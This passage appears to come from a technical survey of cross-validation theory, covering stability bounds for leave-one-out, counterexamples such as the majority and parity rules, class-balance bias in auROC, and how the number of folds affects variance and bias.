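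Classical theory guarantees that the training error of every rule in the class is close to its true risk when n is large compared with d, so D(S) is unlikely to be much below R(S). The mean of D(S) is Rₙ₋₁. The full rule and the deleted rule both have risks close to the best in the class, so R(S) is usually close to R(S∖i) and the gap D(S) − R(S) has a mean near zero. Because the gap is also rarely very negative, it cannot often be very positive. This last step uses Markov's inequality, which is why the bound divides by δ.

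Kearns and Ron call the result a sanity check because it shows only that the deleted estimate is not much worse than the training error in the worst case. Because the bound divides by δ, it requires far more examples than the classical bound for the training error. For straight lines in the plane, it needs about 230 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, while the classical bound, as Kearns and Ron state it, needs about 14,300. They also show that the dependence on 1/δ is unavoidable in general.

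For other algorithms, Kearns and Ron need three conditions:

- The class has a finite VC dimension.
- The algorithm has error stability.
- The deleted estimate is rarely far below the training error.

They prove the third condition for error-stable randomised algorithms that are less likely to pick a rule the more training errors it makes. For an algorithm that only approximately minimises the training error, they have to assume the condition. They find it plausible for gradient descent, because deleting an example removes the force that was reducing its error, but this reasoning is valid only for a single step.

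The dependence on δ improves from 1/δ to 1/√δ when some rule in the class is perfect and the algorithm always fits its sample exactly. The full and deleted rules are then both close to the perfect rule, and so to each other, which gives hypothesis stability.

### Unbounded losses

The constant M rules out squared error with Gaussian labels, because a label can be arbitrarily far from its prediction. The swapping proof uses M only to bound the product of a change in loss and another loss, and Lei bounds that product with Hölder's inequality instead. In one version, if the mean squared loss is at most B² and the mean squared change in loss after a deletion is at most ε², then the MSE is at most B²/n + 6Bε.

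In the earlier example of predicting the mean of Gaussian labels with variance 1, B² is about 3 and ε is about 2/n, so the bound on the MSE is about 24/n, while the true MSE is about 2/n. At n = 1,000, the bound on the typical error is 0.15 and the actual value is 0.045. This factor of 3.4 is reasonably small for a theorem that uses so little information about the algorithm.

Lei also proves bounds that hold with high probability when large losses are sufficiently rare. They limit how far D(S) is from the average risk Rₙ₋₁, not from the risk R(S) of the trained rule. The MSE goes to zero whenever the change in loss does, but the high-probability bounds are useful only if that change shrinks faster than 1/√n.

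Avelin and Viitasaari (2022), in *Concentration inequalities for leave-one-out cross-validation*, bound the distance to R(S) itself. They assume that the data satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, as Gaussian data do, instead of limiting the loss. A function that changes slowly as the data move is then almost always close to its mean. They therefore measure stability by a gradient, the rate at which the loss at a fixed test point changes when all the training examples move slightly. AI agents, supervised by the authors, wrote computer-checked proofs of the paper's main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

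For the sample mean under absolute loss and standard Gaussian labels, their bound gives an allowance of about 0.23 at n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, while the typical error is 0.019. The theory also covers squared loss, though with a slower decay for large errors. They contrast this with a 2019 result of Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, which allows unbounded data but, when the data are Gaussian, covers only losses with a bounded slope.

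Least squares needs an extra step because it is not stable on every sample. If the inputs lie very close together, a tiny change in one label can greatly change the slope of the fitted line. Avelin and Viitasaari therefore prove stability only for samples whose inputs are well spread out, and add the probability of drawing any other sample to the bound. For a straight line with Gaussian inputs and noise, that probability is at most a constant times n e^(−cn) for some c > 0, so the probability that the error exceeds any fixed level still shrinks almost exponentially in n.

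### A weaker condition than hypothesis stability

All the MSE bounds above treat any change in the losses as harmful, even when the changes cancel. Nachum and colleagues proposed a finer measure in 2025. Let R̄(S) be the average true risk of the n deleted rules. The gap then has two parts:

D(S) − R(S) = (D(S) − R̄(S)) + (R̄(S) − R(S))

They call the mean square of R̄(S) − R(S) the squared loss stability. It can be small even if every deletion changes many predictions, as long as the average risk stays about the same. In the earlier five-point sample, R̄ was 0.07 and R was 0.025, so this part of the gap was 0.045. The remaining 0.33 arose because the deleted rules erred on two of the five removed points, far more often than they would on fresh ones. Removing a point near the boundary moves the boundary, and the new rule is then tested where it has become worse.

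Squared loss stability therefore cannot guarantee a small error by itself. For the majority rule with fair-coin labels, this stability is perfect because every rule has a true risk of 0.5, but the covariance between the deleted losses accounts for all of the error beyond the sampling term. Nachum and colleagues prove a decomposition of the MSE that includes this covariance as well as squared loss stability, plus two correction terms that are small when the loss varies little. They show that in that case, good squared loss stability is necessary for a small MSE. The older bounds use stability to control the covariance instead of keeping it as a separate term, which can overstate the error badly.

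## Learning rules for which the estimate is far noisier

The majority rule always predicts the more common label in its sample. When the labels are fair coin flips, its true risk is 0.5. The deleted estimate of this risk from a sample of 100 has a typical error of 0.15, compared with 0.05 for an estimate from a fresh test set of 100 examples.

### A tie among coin flips

The large errors come from ties. A sample with 50 labels of each kind gives D(S) = 1, because every deletion puts the deleted label in the minority. An exercise on aimacode, the online companion to a widely used AI textbook, describes the same case with 100 positive and 100 negative examples. The experimenter expects the majority classifier to score about 50% on leave-one-out, but it scores zero every time.

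Changing one 0 to a 1 in the tied sample removes the problem. With 51 ones and 49 zeros, no single deletion can overturn the majority, so every deleted rule predicts 1 and D(S) is 0.49, the same as the training error. For an even n and a sample with Y ones, D(S) is the smaller of Y/n and 1 − Y/n, except at a tie, where it is 1.

The MSE follows directly. Away from a tie, the squared error is (Y/n − 1/2)², which has a mean of 1/(4n) over all samples. Ties contribute nothing to that mean, because Y/n is then exactly 1/2, but the deleted estimate is off by 1/2 there. So

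MSE = P(tie)/4 + 1/(4n)

At n = 100 the chance of a tie is 0.080, and the MSE is 0.0199 + 0.0025 = 0.0224. For large n, P(tie) is close to √(2/(πn)), so the first term of the MSE shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, and the typical error as n^(−1/4).

| n | P(tie) | Typical error of D(S) | Fresh test set of size n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.081 | 0.016 |
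| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Halving the error takes about sixteen times as many examples, instead of four.

On most samples the deleted estimate is close to the risk. At n = 100, 92% of samples have no tie, and on those D(S) averages 0.457, which is slightly too low. On the other 8% it is 1. Its overall average is exactly 0.5, so the estimate is unbiased. The training error equals D(S) on every sample except the ties, where it is 0.5, so its MSE is 1/(4n). For this rule, the training error takes the least computation of the estimates, yet it is as accurate as a fresh test set of n points and has a third of the deleted estimate's root-mean-square error.

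The problem also occurs with odd sample sizes. If n = 101 and the rule predicts 0 whenever its training labels are tied, a sample with 51 ones gives D(S) = 1, and the typical error is 0.149. Breaking ties at random reduces it to 0.111. A clear majority in the population does help. If 60% of labels are 1, the chance of a tie is 0.010 at n = 100 and less than one in ten billion at n = 1,000.

The majority rule is also the example Kearns and Ron used to show that their upper bound has to divide by δ, the permitted probability of failure. The leave-one-out estimate for this rule is off by 1/2 with probability of order 1/√n, whereas a bound with log(1/δ) instead would imply that an error that large is exponentially unlikely.

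### From one tie to a bound for every empirical risk minimiser

With K folds of m = n/K examples each, removing a fold can overturn the majority even if the sample is some way from a tie. The number of ones in a fold varies by about √m, so the danger zone is about √m wide and a sample lands in it with probability of order √(m/n). But the damage is smaller. A single deleted example is entirely of one label, while a fold of m examples is only slightly unbalanced, by about 1/√m, so the estimate is off by about that much. Multiplying the probability by the squared error gives

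√(m/n) × 1/m = 1/√(mn) = √K/n

This is only a sketch, but Nachum and colleagues proved in 2025 that the order is right, using an exact formula for the covariance between the average losses on two folds:

Cov = 2⁻ⁿ Σⱼ C(m − 1, j)² C(n − 2m, ⌊(n − m)/2⌋ − j)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and j runs from 0 to m − 1. The MSE is (1 − 1/K) Cov + 1/(4n). For n = 100 the formula gives:

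| Folds K | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 0.089 |
| 50 | 0.111 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 0.150 |

In a 2026 follow-up, Nachum and colleagues derive the formula more neatly. The average loss on a fold, minus 1/2, is the product of the fold's own label imbalance and a vote of +1/2 or −1/2 determined by all the other folds. They multiply these expressions for folds 1 and 2, then regroup the factors so that each fold's imbalance is paired with the vote that includes that fold. Once the remaining folds are fixed, the two regrouped products are independent and have the same distribution, so the covariance is the mean of a square and can't be negative.

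The lower bound for the majority rule extends to empirical risk minimisation over any class that contains two rules with different predictions at some input x₀. Suppose every example has the input x₀ and a fair coin decides which of the two predictions is the correct label. An empirical risk minimiser then has to predict the more common label at x₀, so it behaves like the majority rule. For every K, the worst-case MSE of its K-fold estimate is therefore at least a constant times √K/n. For leave-one-out, where K = n, this bound is a constant times 1/√n.

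The 2025 statement of this result claimed more than its proof supports. Nachum and colleagues took a minimum over K on one side of the bound while leaving K on the other, and concluded that no empirical risk minimiser can reach an MSE of order 1/n. But √K/n is of order 1/n when K is fixed, and the majority rule reaches that order on coin flips with two or three folds. The follow-up limits the claim to numbers of folds that grow with n. It also corrects the best K for this example to two. Three folds minimise the covariance, but the covariance is multiplied by 1 − 1/K in the MSE, and this factor is smaller for two folds. With two folds, the MSE is still 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64 times that of a fresh test set of size n.

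Using fewer folds reduces the estimate's mean squared error (MSE) here, even though removing a larger block changes the majority rule's prediction more often and so makes the rule less stable. Upper bounds based on hypothesis stability therefore rise as K falls, while the true MSE falls. According to Nachum and colleagues, such a bound exceeds the true MSE by a factor of order n at K = 2. They propose the majority rule as a minimum test for any future theory of cross-validation.

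All this concerns the worst case and does not show that a decision tree or a regression on informative features has an error of order n^(−1/4). The construction requires two rules that are almost equally good on the population but give different predictions, and a sample that does not separate them.

### Where the error comes from

The MSE decomposition from the 2025 paper makes it possible to see why different algorithms fail. For leave-one-out, let ℓᵢ be the loss on zᵢ of the rule trained without it, and Rᵢ the true risk of that rule. With R̄ again the average of the n deleted risks, Nachum and colleagues show that

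MSE = E(R̄ − R)² + (1 − 1/n) Cov(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) + σ̄²/n + C

The first term is the squared loss stability, and the second comes from the covariance between deleted losses. The third is the sampling term. In it, σ̄² is the variance of a deleted rule's loss over fresh examples, averaged over samples. The correction C equals 2 Cov(R, R₁ − ℓ₁) − (1 − 1/n) Cov(R₁, R₂). It is zero when the true risk is the same on every sample. For K folds, K replaces n in the factors 1 − 1/n, and the average loss on a fold replaces ℓᵢ.

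The paper gives the sampling term as σ̄²/m in Lemma 4.1, where m is the fold size, but as σ̄²/n in Theorem 4.3. The proof gives σ̄²/n, and a constant rule that errs half the time confirms it. The leave-one-out estimate of that rule's risk has an MSE of 0.25/n, whereas the lemma's version, with m = 1, would make it 0.25 at every sample size.

For the majority rule on coin flips, the covariance between two deleted losses is a quarter of the probability that the other n − 2 labels are tied, or 0.0201 at n = 100. The two losses are related only when there is such a tie. The rule trained without z₁ then predicts the label of z₂, and the rule trained without z₂ predicts the label of z₁, so both are right if the labels agree and wrong if they differ.

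The next table compares this with three other algorithms at n = 100. The constant rule is wrong half the time. The parity rule is applied to coin-flip labels and predicts 0 if its sample contains an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. The last row is the artificial algorithm from earlier whose deleted estimate is always exactly right.

| Algorithm | Loss stability | Covariance term | Sampling term | C | MSE |
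| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Majority rule | 0 | 0.0199 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0224 |
| Parity rule | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Artificial algorithm | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.005 | 0 |

A lack of loss stability can also cause almost all of the error. For the algorithm that learns linear functions over a finite field, with d = 10 and q = 101, the deleted estimate has an MSE of about 0.98 at n = 10. The first term accounts for about 0.95 of it, because the full rule is usually perfect and the deleted rules hardly ever are. For this algorithm, more folds are better once n exceeds d. At n = 12, leave-one-out trains on 11 examples and has an MSE of order 1/q², but four folds leave only 9 examples for training, which are too few to identify the function, and the MSE is close to 1.

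A negative covariance cannot make up for poor loss stability. The variance of D(S) is never negative, so with the 0-1 loss the covariance cannot fall below −1/(4(n − 1)). From a bound of this kind, Nachum and colleagues derive a lower bound on the MSE that is close to the squared loss stability when the true risk varies little between samples. For leave-one-out, their lower bound subtracts twice the product of the standard deviations of the true risk and the loss. It improves on the fact that the MSE is at least the squared bias only if the standard deviation of the true risk is at least about two thirds that of the loss.

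### Rules whose estimate never improves

The parity rule has an MSE of 0.25 at every n. If the sample contains an even number of ones, deleting a 1 leaves an odd number, so the rule correctly predicts 1. Deleting a 0 leaves an even number, so the rule correctly predicts 0. D(S) is therefore 0, and by the same reasoning it is 1 when the number of ones is odd. The true risk is 0.5 in both cases, so the estimate is always off by 0.5.

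Kearns and Ron found an example of the same kind that needs no random labels. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, all equally likely, with N even, and the correct label is always 0. The rule hₜ predicts 1 at x when the remainder of t + x on division by N is below N/2, and 0 otherwise, so every rule is wrong on exactly half of the inputs. The algorithm sets t to the sum of the inputs in its sample. With N = 10, the sample 3, 4, 5 sums to 12. Deleting 3 gives t = 9. Testing the new rule at 3 adds the 3 back, which gives 12 with remainder 2, so the rule wrongly predicts 1. The other two deletions also give 12, so D(S) = 1. The sample 3, 4, 9 sums to 16, which has remainder 6, so the prediction after each deletion is correct and D(S) = 0.

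This algorithm has perfect error stability, because all its rules have the same true risk. Its class also has a VC dimension of only 2. The example proves that these two properties together do not guarantee an accurate deleted estimate. However, the algorithm chooses its rule without regard to training error, and Kearns and Ron's upper bounds require a condition on that error.

The square-wave rule of Nachum and colleagues extends the parity example to larger folds. It counts the ones in its sample, divides by √m, rounds down, and predicts 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. The prediction therefore switches each time the count rises by √m, so every sample is close to a switching point, whereas the majority rule has only one and most samples are far from it. Near a switch from 0 to 1, removing a fold with many ones leaves too few for the rule to predict 1, so it predicts 0 and the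 fold's loss is high, just as at a tie. Near a switch from 1 to 0, the losses are low. All folds share the same total count, so their losses err in the same direction, and averaging over more folds does not cancel the errors.

On coin-flip labels, the covariance between folds is about 0.042/m for large m, whatever the value of n. With ten folds of 10,000 examples, cross-validation has a typical error of 0.0025. Testing a fixed rule on one such fold would give a typical error of 0.0050, and testing it on 100,000 fresh examples would give 0.0016. With a thousand such folds, n is 10 million and a fresh test set of that size would have a typical error of 0.0002, but cross-validation still has 0.0021. Apart from a constant factor, it is no more accurate than testing on a single fold. When m = 1, the rule is the parity rule, and the estimate's MSE is 1/4, exactly that of a test on one coin-flip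 label.

Nobody would use such a rule in practice, but it settles the theoretical question of whether averaging over many folds always reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

### Two further lower bounds of Kearns and Ron

Kearns and Ron's upper bound for empirical risk minimisers grows with the VC dimension d, and their Theorem 5.2 shows that some dependence on d is unavoidable. Its construction uses a class of rules on an interval that switch between 0 and 1 at d points, and the true labels follow one of these rules. The algorithm picks the true rule if it fits the data when the number of examples is even, and puts each switch as far left as the data allow when the number is odd. For even n, the full rule is therefore perfect, but each deleted rule is trained on an odd number of examples and has its switches too far left. The last example before each true switch is misclassified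 when it is deleted, which gives d errors in n tests. At n = 1,000 and d = 10, D(S) is 0.01 and R(S) is 0.

The full construction adds two special inputs, on which the algorithm's predictions also differ between even and odd samples, so that hypothesis stability fails as well. With these inputs the algorithm only approximately minimises the training error, although the theorem describes it as a minimiser. The gap of order d/n is also much smaller than the upper bound, which is of order √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors.

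Theorem 5.3 is the mistaken claim, mentioned earlier, that an accurate deleted estimate requires error stability. Nachum and colleagues trace the mistake to one step of the proof. Kearns and Ron assume that the deleted rule's risk exceeds the full rule's by at least β₂ with probability at least β₁/2, and conclude that the gap D(S) − R(S) has a mean of at least β₁β₂/2. The mean gap does equal the mean difference in risk, but that difference may be negative on other samples. If it is +1 on half of all samples and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, but the proof would give at least 1/2. The argument works for an algorithm whose true risk never rises when it receives another example, because the differences then cannot cancel.

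### The shift in class balance on real data

Deleting any example moves the class balance of the training set away from that example's label, whether or not the sample is near a tie. In a sample with 50 ones and 50 zeros, the training labels average 49/99 when the deleted label is 1 and 50/99 when it is 0. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) call this effect distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* and credit Kohavi with briefly observing it in 1995.

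Despite its name, the effect is consistent with the identity E D(S) = Rₙ₋₁. The shift is a correlation across the n deletions within one sample. Over repeated samples, zᵢ is independent of the other examples, and the average loss is still unbiased. The effect distorts measures that pool and rank all n deleted predictions the most. The most common is the auROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A model that ignores its inputs and always outputs the mean of its training labels gives every deleted positive a slightly lower score than every deleted negative, so its auROC is 0. If it outputs minus the mean instead, its auROC is a perfect 1.

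Austin and colleagues tested ordinary models on generated data sets, mostly of 250 or more examples, with 20 random features and labels unrelated to them. A sound evaluation should therefore give an auROC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression with a ridge penalty averaged 0.23, while random forests and five-nearest-neighbour rules both averaged 0.48. The difference comes from the penalty, because a heavily penalised model predicts little more than the mean of its training labels. At strong penalties the auROC was 0 in every setting.

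The effect was smaller on real data, where the features carry information. On 49 public data sets, each cut down to at most 50 examples, the median auROC of penalised logistic regression was 0.74 with leave-one-out and 0.81 with a corrected version. On several data sets it was 0 with leave-one-out, but never below 0.4 with the correction. The authors also re-evaluated four published medical models:

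| Prediction task | Leave-one-out auROC | Corrected auROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preterm birth | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Complications of cancer immunotherapy | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

These changes would rarely alter a conclusion. They matter more for tuning, because the effect worsens the scores of strongly regularised models most. On the immunotherapy data, leave-one-out favoured a much weaker penalty than the corrected version did.

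The correction, which Austin and colleagues call rebalanced leave-one-out, also removes a random training example with the opposite label at each deletion. Every training set then has n − 2 examples and the same class balance. In the simulations with random labels, this brought the auROC of logistic regression back to 0.5. Leaving out larger folds also works if each fold has exactly the class balance of the whole sample. Folds of five met this condition when 20% of labels were 1, but not when 10% were. In regression, removing one more example may not restore the mean exactly, so the method removes the one that comes closest without overshooting, and the improvement is smaller.

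Rebalancing can inflate performance when the measure is the error rate, as the majority rule shows, contrary to the paper's claim. Removing one example of each label leaves the margin between the classes unchanged, so each training set has the same majority as the full sample, and the rebalanced estimate equals the training error. On 100 coin flips it averages 0.46, which is 0.04 too low, although its typical error is 0.05, compared with 0.15 without rebalancing. The proof of unbiasedness fails because the choice of the second example to remove depends on the deleted example's label, so the training set is no longer independent of the test example.

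### Warning signs in one's own data

A result clearly worse than guessing, such as an auROC of 0.1 or an error rate far above the share of the smaller class, is the plainest sign that the deletions themselves are driving the predictions. Uninformative features can make a model useless, but not reliably wrong. The risk is greatest when the classes are almost equal in size and the model is close to a constant, because of either a heavy penalty or weak features.

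Shuffling the labels is a direct test. It keeps the class counts but destroys any real relationship between inputs and labels, so the auROC should average about 0.5 over many shuffles. If it averages 0.2, the auROC on the real labels is probably too low as well. Another test is to compare the deleted rules on a fixed set of inputs. If they mostly predict 0 when a 1 was deleted and 1 when a 0 was deleted, the sample is near a tie.

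The training error is also informative when the class of rules is very simple compared with n, because it is then close to the true risk. For a choice between two constant rules, a deleted estimate of 1 is not credible when the training error is 0.5. For a flexible model, overfitting could explain the same gap.

Finally, one can drop two examples at random and recompute the estimate, which should hardly change if it is reliable. For the majority rule with 50 labels of each kind, it stays at 1 about half the time and falls to 0.49 otherwise. Dropping a single example can also reveal that an estimate is too low. Under the parity rule, an estimate of 0 becomes 1 when one example labelled 1 is removed.

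## Leave-one-out or fewer folds

Textbooks often warn that leave-one-out has low bias but high variance, and recommend five or ten folds instead. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the usual explanation in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which is that the n training sets are nearly identical. The n losses then tend to be high or low together, so averaging them removes little of the noise.

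The claim that leave-one-out has higher variance than cross-validation with fewer folds seems to rest on simulations from Efron's 1983 paper, which mainly compared leave-one-out with the training error and several versions of the bootstrap. Kohavi cited that paper in 1995 when he wrote that leave-one-out is almost unbiased but has high variance. Efron's results show that the estimate is noisy in small samples, but not that overlapping training sets cause the noise or that fewer folds would reduce it.

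### What overlap does to the variance

Overlap between training sets correlates the losses, but using fewer folds also creates overlap, because a single rule then predicts every example in a fold. With two folds, the same rule predicts both examples in about half of all pairs, so those two predictions share all their training examples.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, work out how these effects add up. In K-fold cross-validation, each example serves once as a test point and K − 1 times as a training point. Two functions describe what an example z contributes in these roles:

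- The test influence a(z) is the expected loss on z, averaged over all training sets, minus the average risk.
- The training influence b(z) is the change in the expected true risk when one of the training examples is known to be z, multiplied by the number of training examples.

Write D_K(S) for the K-fold estimate and m = n − n/K for the size of each training set. Then

D_K(S) − R_m = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(zᵢ) + b(zᵢ)] + joint effects

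The joint effects are the part that depends on two or more examples together. For example, a training example with a high label improves the prediction for a test example whose label is also high, but worsens it for one whose label is low. These effects are uncorrelated with the sum, and the examples are independent, so

Var(D_K) = Var(a + b)/n + Var(joint effects)

This holds exactly at every n. The first term depends on K only through the training size m. If the joint effects are small and the two influences stabilize as m grows, the variance is the same for every K, up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

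The covariances between pairs of losses show why overlap makes no difference at this order. Let s² be the variance of b, and c the covariance of a and b. The table gives the first-order covariances, multiplied by n.

| Folds | Two losses in the same fold | Two losses in different folds | Average over all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2s² | 4c | s² + 2c |
| 10 | 1.11s² | 0.99s² + 2.22c | s² + 2c |
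| n | no such pairs | s² + 2c | s² + 2c |

The s² terms come from training examples that two rules share. The c terms arise when each example helps to train the rule that predicts the other. With two folds, rules from different folds share no training examples, but losses in the same fold share all of them. The average is the same as for leave-one-out.

### A case with an exact formula

Take again the algorithm that predicts the mean label, with squared error and Gaussian labels of variance 1. The variance of its K-fold estimate has a short formula:

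Var(D_K) = (2/n²) (n − K + K⁴/(K − 1)³)

The term n − K comes from the spread of labels within folds, and the last term from the differences between fold means. In this example D_K(S) and R(S) vary independently, which makes the error against the true risk easy to compute as well. For n = 100:

| Folds | Variance of the estimate | Bias | Typical error against R(S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0100 | 0.152 |
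| 5 | 0.0210 | 0.0025 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.0207 | 0.0011 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 0.0206 | 0.0001 | 0.144 |

Leave-one-out has the smallest bias and, contrary to the textbook warning, the smallest variance. But its advantage over ten-fold cross-validation is too small to matter.

### The conditions and the numerical checks

For the variance not to depend on K to first order, O'Connell and Speiser need independent examples, a symmetric algorithm and splits chosen without looking at the data. They also need two less routine conditions:

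- The variance of the joint effects shrinks faster than 1/n.
- The influences approach the same limits for every K. This is the usual case when each fit depends only on its own training set. It fails if, for example, the analyst sets a ridge penalty in proportion to n and keeps it for the smaller training sets, because the penalty per training example then depends on K.

The variances of leave-one-out and of fewer folds first differ in terms of order 1/n². Leave-one-out has the smallest variance through that order if the effects of pairs of examples also stabilize, the variance of the joint effects of three or more examples shrinks faster than 1/n², and Var(a + b) does not increase with the training size.

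The last requirement can fail. O'Connell and Speiser give the example of a probability forecast halfway between the training mean and 3/4, with squared error as the loss. Var(a + b) then rises with the training size if the true proportion of 1s is between 5/12 and 1/2. But the effect is tiny. At a proportion of 0.45, their formulas imply that two-fold cross-validation would need about 310 repetitions before its variance fell below that of leave-one-out.

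They checked the theory on 100,000 simulated data sets at each of three sample sizes. The algorithm was a smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the training labels and gives nearby examples more weight. With squared error, the variances were:

| Folds | n = 250 | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.0243 | 0.00535 |
| 5 | 0.0214 | 0.00517 |
| 10 | 0.0211 | 0.00515 |
| n | 0.0210 | 0.00514 |

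Across all the designs and losses tested, the measured variances were within 6% of predictions based on single examples and pairs. The smoother meets the conditions for a first-order tie, so the simulation confirms the formulas but doesn't show how common such algorithms are.

One-nearest-neighbour regression does not meet these conditions. Each prediction depends on one training label, so the joint effect of that label and the test label stays large. In simulations of five-fold cross-validation, joint effects accounted for at least 40% of the variance at n = 250, 1,000 and 4,000. The first-order result therefore doesn't determine how many folds are best for this rule.

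### Variance around the average risk and error against the true risk

These simulated variances all measure the spread of the estimate around the average risk, not its gap from R(S). The same expansion can be used to find the variance of that gap. To first order, R(S) differs from its average by (1/n) Σᵢ b(zᵢ), because the n examples affect R(S) only through training. Subtracting this from the expansion of D_K(S) cancels the training influences. If the joint effects in R(S) are also small, the variance of the gap is Var(a)/n for every K, which is the sampling error of a fresh test set of size n.

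In the simulation with the smoother, Var(a) is 7.8 and Var(a + b) is 5.1. At n = 250, the estimate's typical first-order error is therefore 0.18 around the true risk R(S) and 0.14 around the average risk. The second error is smaller because a and b are negatively correlated. The two errors agree when the algorithm minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, because the training influence then tends to zero. This happens, for example, when maximum likelihood fits a logistic regression and the analyst scores it by log loss.

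The proof that leave-one-out has the smallest variance does not automatically apply to the gap between D_K(S) and R(S), because their covariance could change the ranking at order 1/n².

### Why the majority rule behaves differently

Nachum and colleagues found that, for the majority rule on coin-flip labels, the risk estimate gets noisier with more folds, and three folds minimise the covariance between folds. The true risk is always 0.5 here, so the estimate's variance around the average risk equals the variance of the gap between the estimate and the true risk.

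This is compatible with the variance identity because both influences are zero. For leave-one-out with even n, either label is equally likely to be the majority among the n − 1 training labels. The expected loss on any test example is therefore 0.5, so a(z) = 0. No training example can change the true risk, so b(z) = 0 too. Joint effects produce all of the variance, which is of order 1/√n, whereas the first-order result requires their contribution to shrink faster than 1/n.

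The variance also rises with the training size. O'Connell and Speiser show that, at a given training size, averaging over all possible splits gives the smallest variance any scheme of their kind can reach. At n = 100, a single two-fold run, which trains on 50 labels, has a variance of 0.0041, so the minimum for that training size is at most 0.0041. With 99 training labels, the minimum is 0.0224, the variance of leave-one-out.

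They call such a rise counterintuitive for a well-behaved learner. But the majority rule is an ordinary empirical risk minimiser, and it behaves this way only when the two labels are about equally common. With a clear majority in the population and a large sample, the number of folds hardly matters.

Older upper bounds do not capture this behaviour. In 2013, Kumar and co-authors used a form of loss stability to bound the variance of K-fold cross-validation. For the majority rule, Nachum and colleagues find that this bound is of order 1/√n for every K, although the true MSE with two or three folds is of order 1/n. They also point out that the bound concerns a rule picked at random from the K trained ones. Nobody normally uses that rule, and the bound leaves out the bias from training on fewer than n examples.

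### The bias of using fewer folds

K-fold cross-validation estimates the average risk at size n − n/K, so its bias is the drop in the learning curve over the last n/K examples. In the earlier least-squares example with 50 examples and 10 Gaussian features, the biases are:

| Folds | Training size | Expected estimate/σ² | Bias/σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 1.714 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.345 | 0.088 |
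| 10 | 45 | 1.294 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 49 | 1.263 | 0.007 |

The sampling error is about 0.25σ², so the bias of ten folds adds only about 1% to the typical error, while the bias of two folds is larger than the sampling error. With 45 features instead of 10, even ten folds are too few. Each rule is then fitted to 45 examples with 45 features, and the ten-fold estimate has an infinite expectation. The leave-one-out estimate has an expectation of 16σ², and the true average risk is 12.25σ².

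Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, bound the bias for uniformly stable algorithms. Suppose that removing one of i training examples changes any loss by at most C/i. Removing a whole fold, one example at a time, then changes it by at most

C (1/(m + 1) + … + 1/n) ≤ C log(K/(K − 1))

The bound is 0.69C for two folds, 0.22C for five and 0.11C for ten, whatever the sample size. For leave-one-out it is about C/n.

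Aghbalou and colleagues also construct a regression problem in which the error is this large. For a loss bounded by M, and any n up to e^M, the expected error of K-fold cross-validation is at least 2 log(K/(K − 1))(1 − 1/M). With M = 10 and ten folds, this is 0.19 for n up to about 22,000. They conclude that K-fold cross-validation can be inconsistent, meaning that its error need not vanish as n grows. But M must be at least log n, so this lower bound persists only if M grows with n. In a fixed problem with a bounded loss and a learning curve that never rises, the average risk converges, so the bias goes to zero for any fixed K.

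Aghbalou and colleagues prove that the error of a corrected K-fold estimate, of the kind Burman proposed, has a bound that shrinks with n for uniformly stable algorithms. The correction matters more for K-fold than for leave-one-out.

### Repeating K-fold cross-validation

A K-fold estimate depends on how the examples happen to fall into folds. Analysts often repeat the procedure with new random partitions and average the results. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, with R repetitions,

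variance = V(m) + N/R

where N is the noise from one random partition and V(m) is the variance that would remain after unlimited repetition. Repetition leaves V(m) and the bias unchanged, since every rule still trains on m examples.

In the smoother simulation at n = 250, repeating the random partition without limit would reduce the variance from 0.0243 to 0.0213 with two folds, but only from 0.0214 to 0.0211 with five. Leave-one-out has no partition noise to remove, and its variance is 0.0210.

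One run with many folds can be better than several runs with few folds when the number of fits is fixed. O'Connell and Speiser prove this through order 1/n² under the conditions that favour leave-one-out, plus one more. The effect of a training example on the loss at a test example must not be positively correlated with the joint effect of two training examples on the true risk. The mean-label example meets this condition. For n = 100 and 50 fits, one run with 50 folds has a variance of 0.02062, five runs with ten folds have 0.02067, and 25 runs with two folds have 0.02109. The order is as predicted, but the first two differ by only a quarter of a percent.

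Independent random splits give a much more variable estimate than cross-validation with the same amount of training. In the same smoother simulation, the variance was 0.0515 for ten random splits with 10% of the examples held out, compared with 0.0211 for ten-fold cross-validation. Both methods train ten rules, each on 90% of the examples, but about 35% of the examples are never held out in the random splits, while others are held out several times.

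The results change when the score compares pairs of cases, as the auROC does. K-fold cross-validation compares only positive and negative cases in the same fold, so more folds mean fewer comparisons. At n = 250 the variance was 0.00086 with two folds, 0.00077 with five and 0.00078 with ten. Leave-one-out has no pairs within a fold, and pooling its predictions causes the class-balance problem that Austin and colleagues found. Leave-pair-out instead holds out every positive–negative pair in turn. A version that needs less computation divides each class into K folds and holds out every combination of a positive and a negative fold, which takes K² fits.

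### The bootstrap alternative

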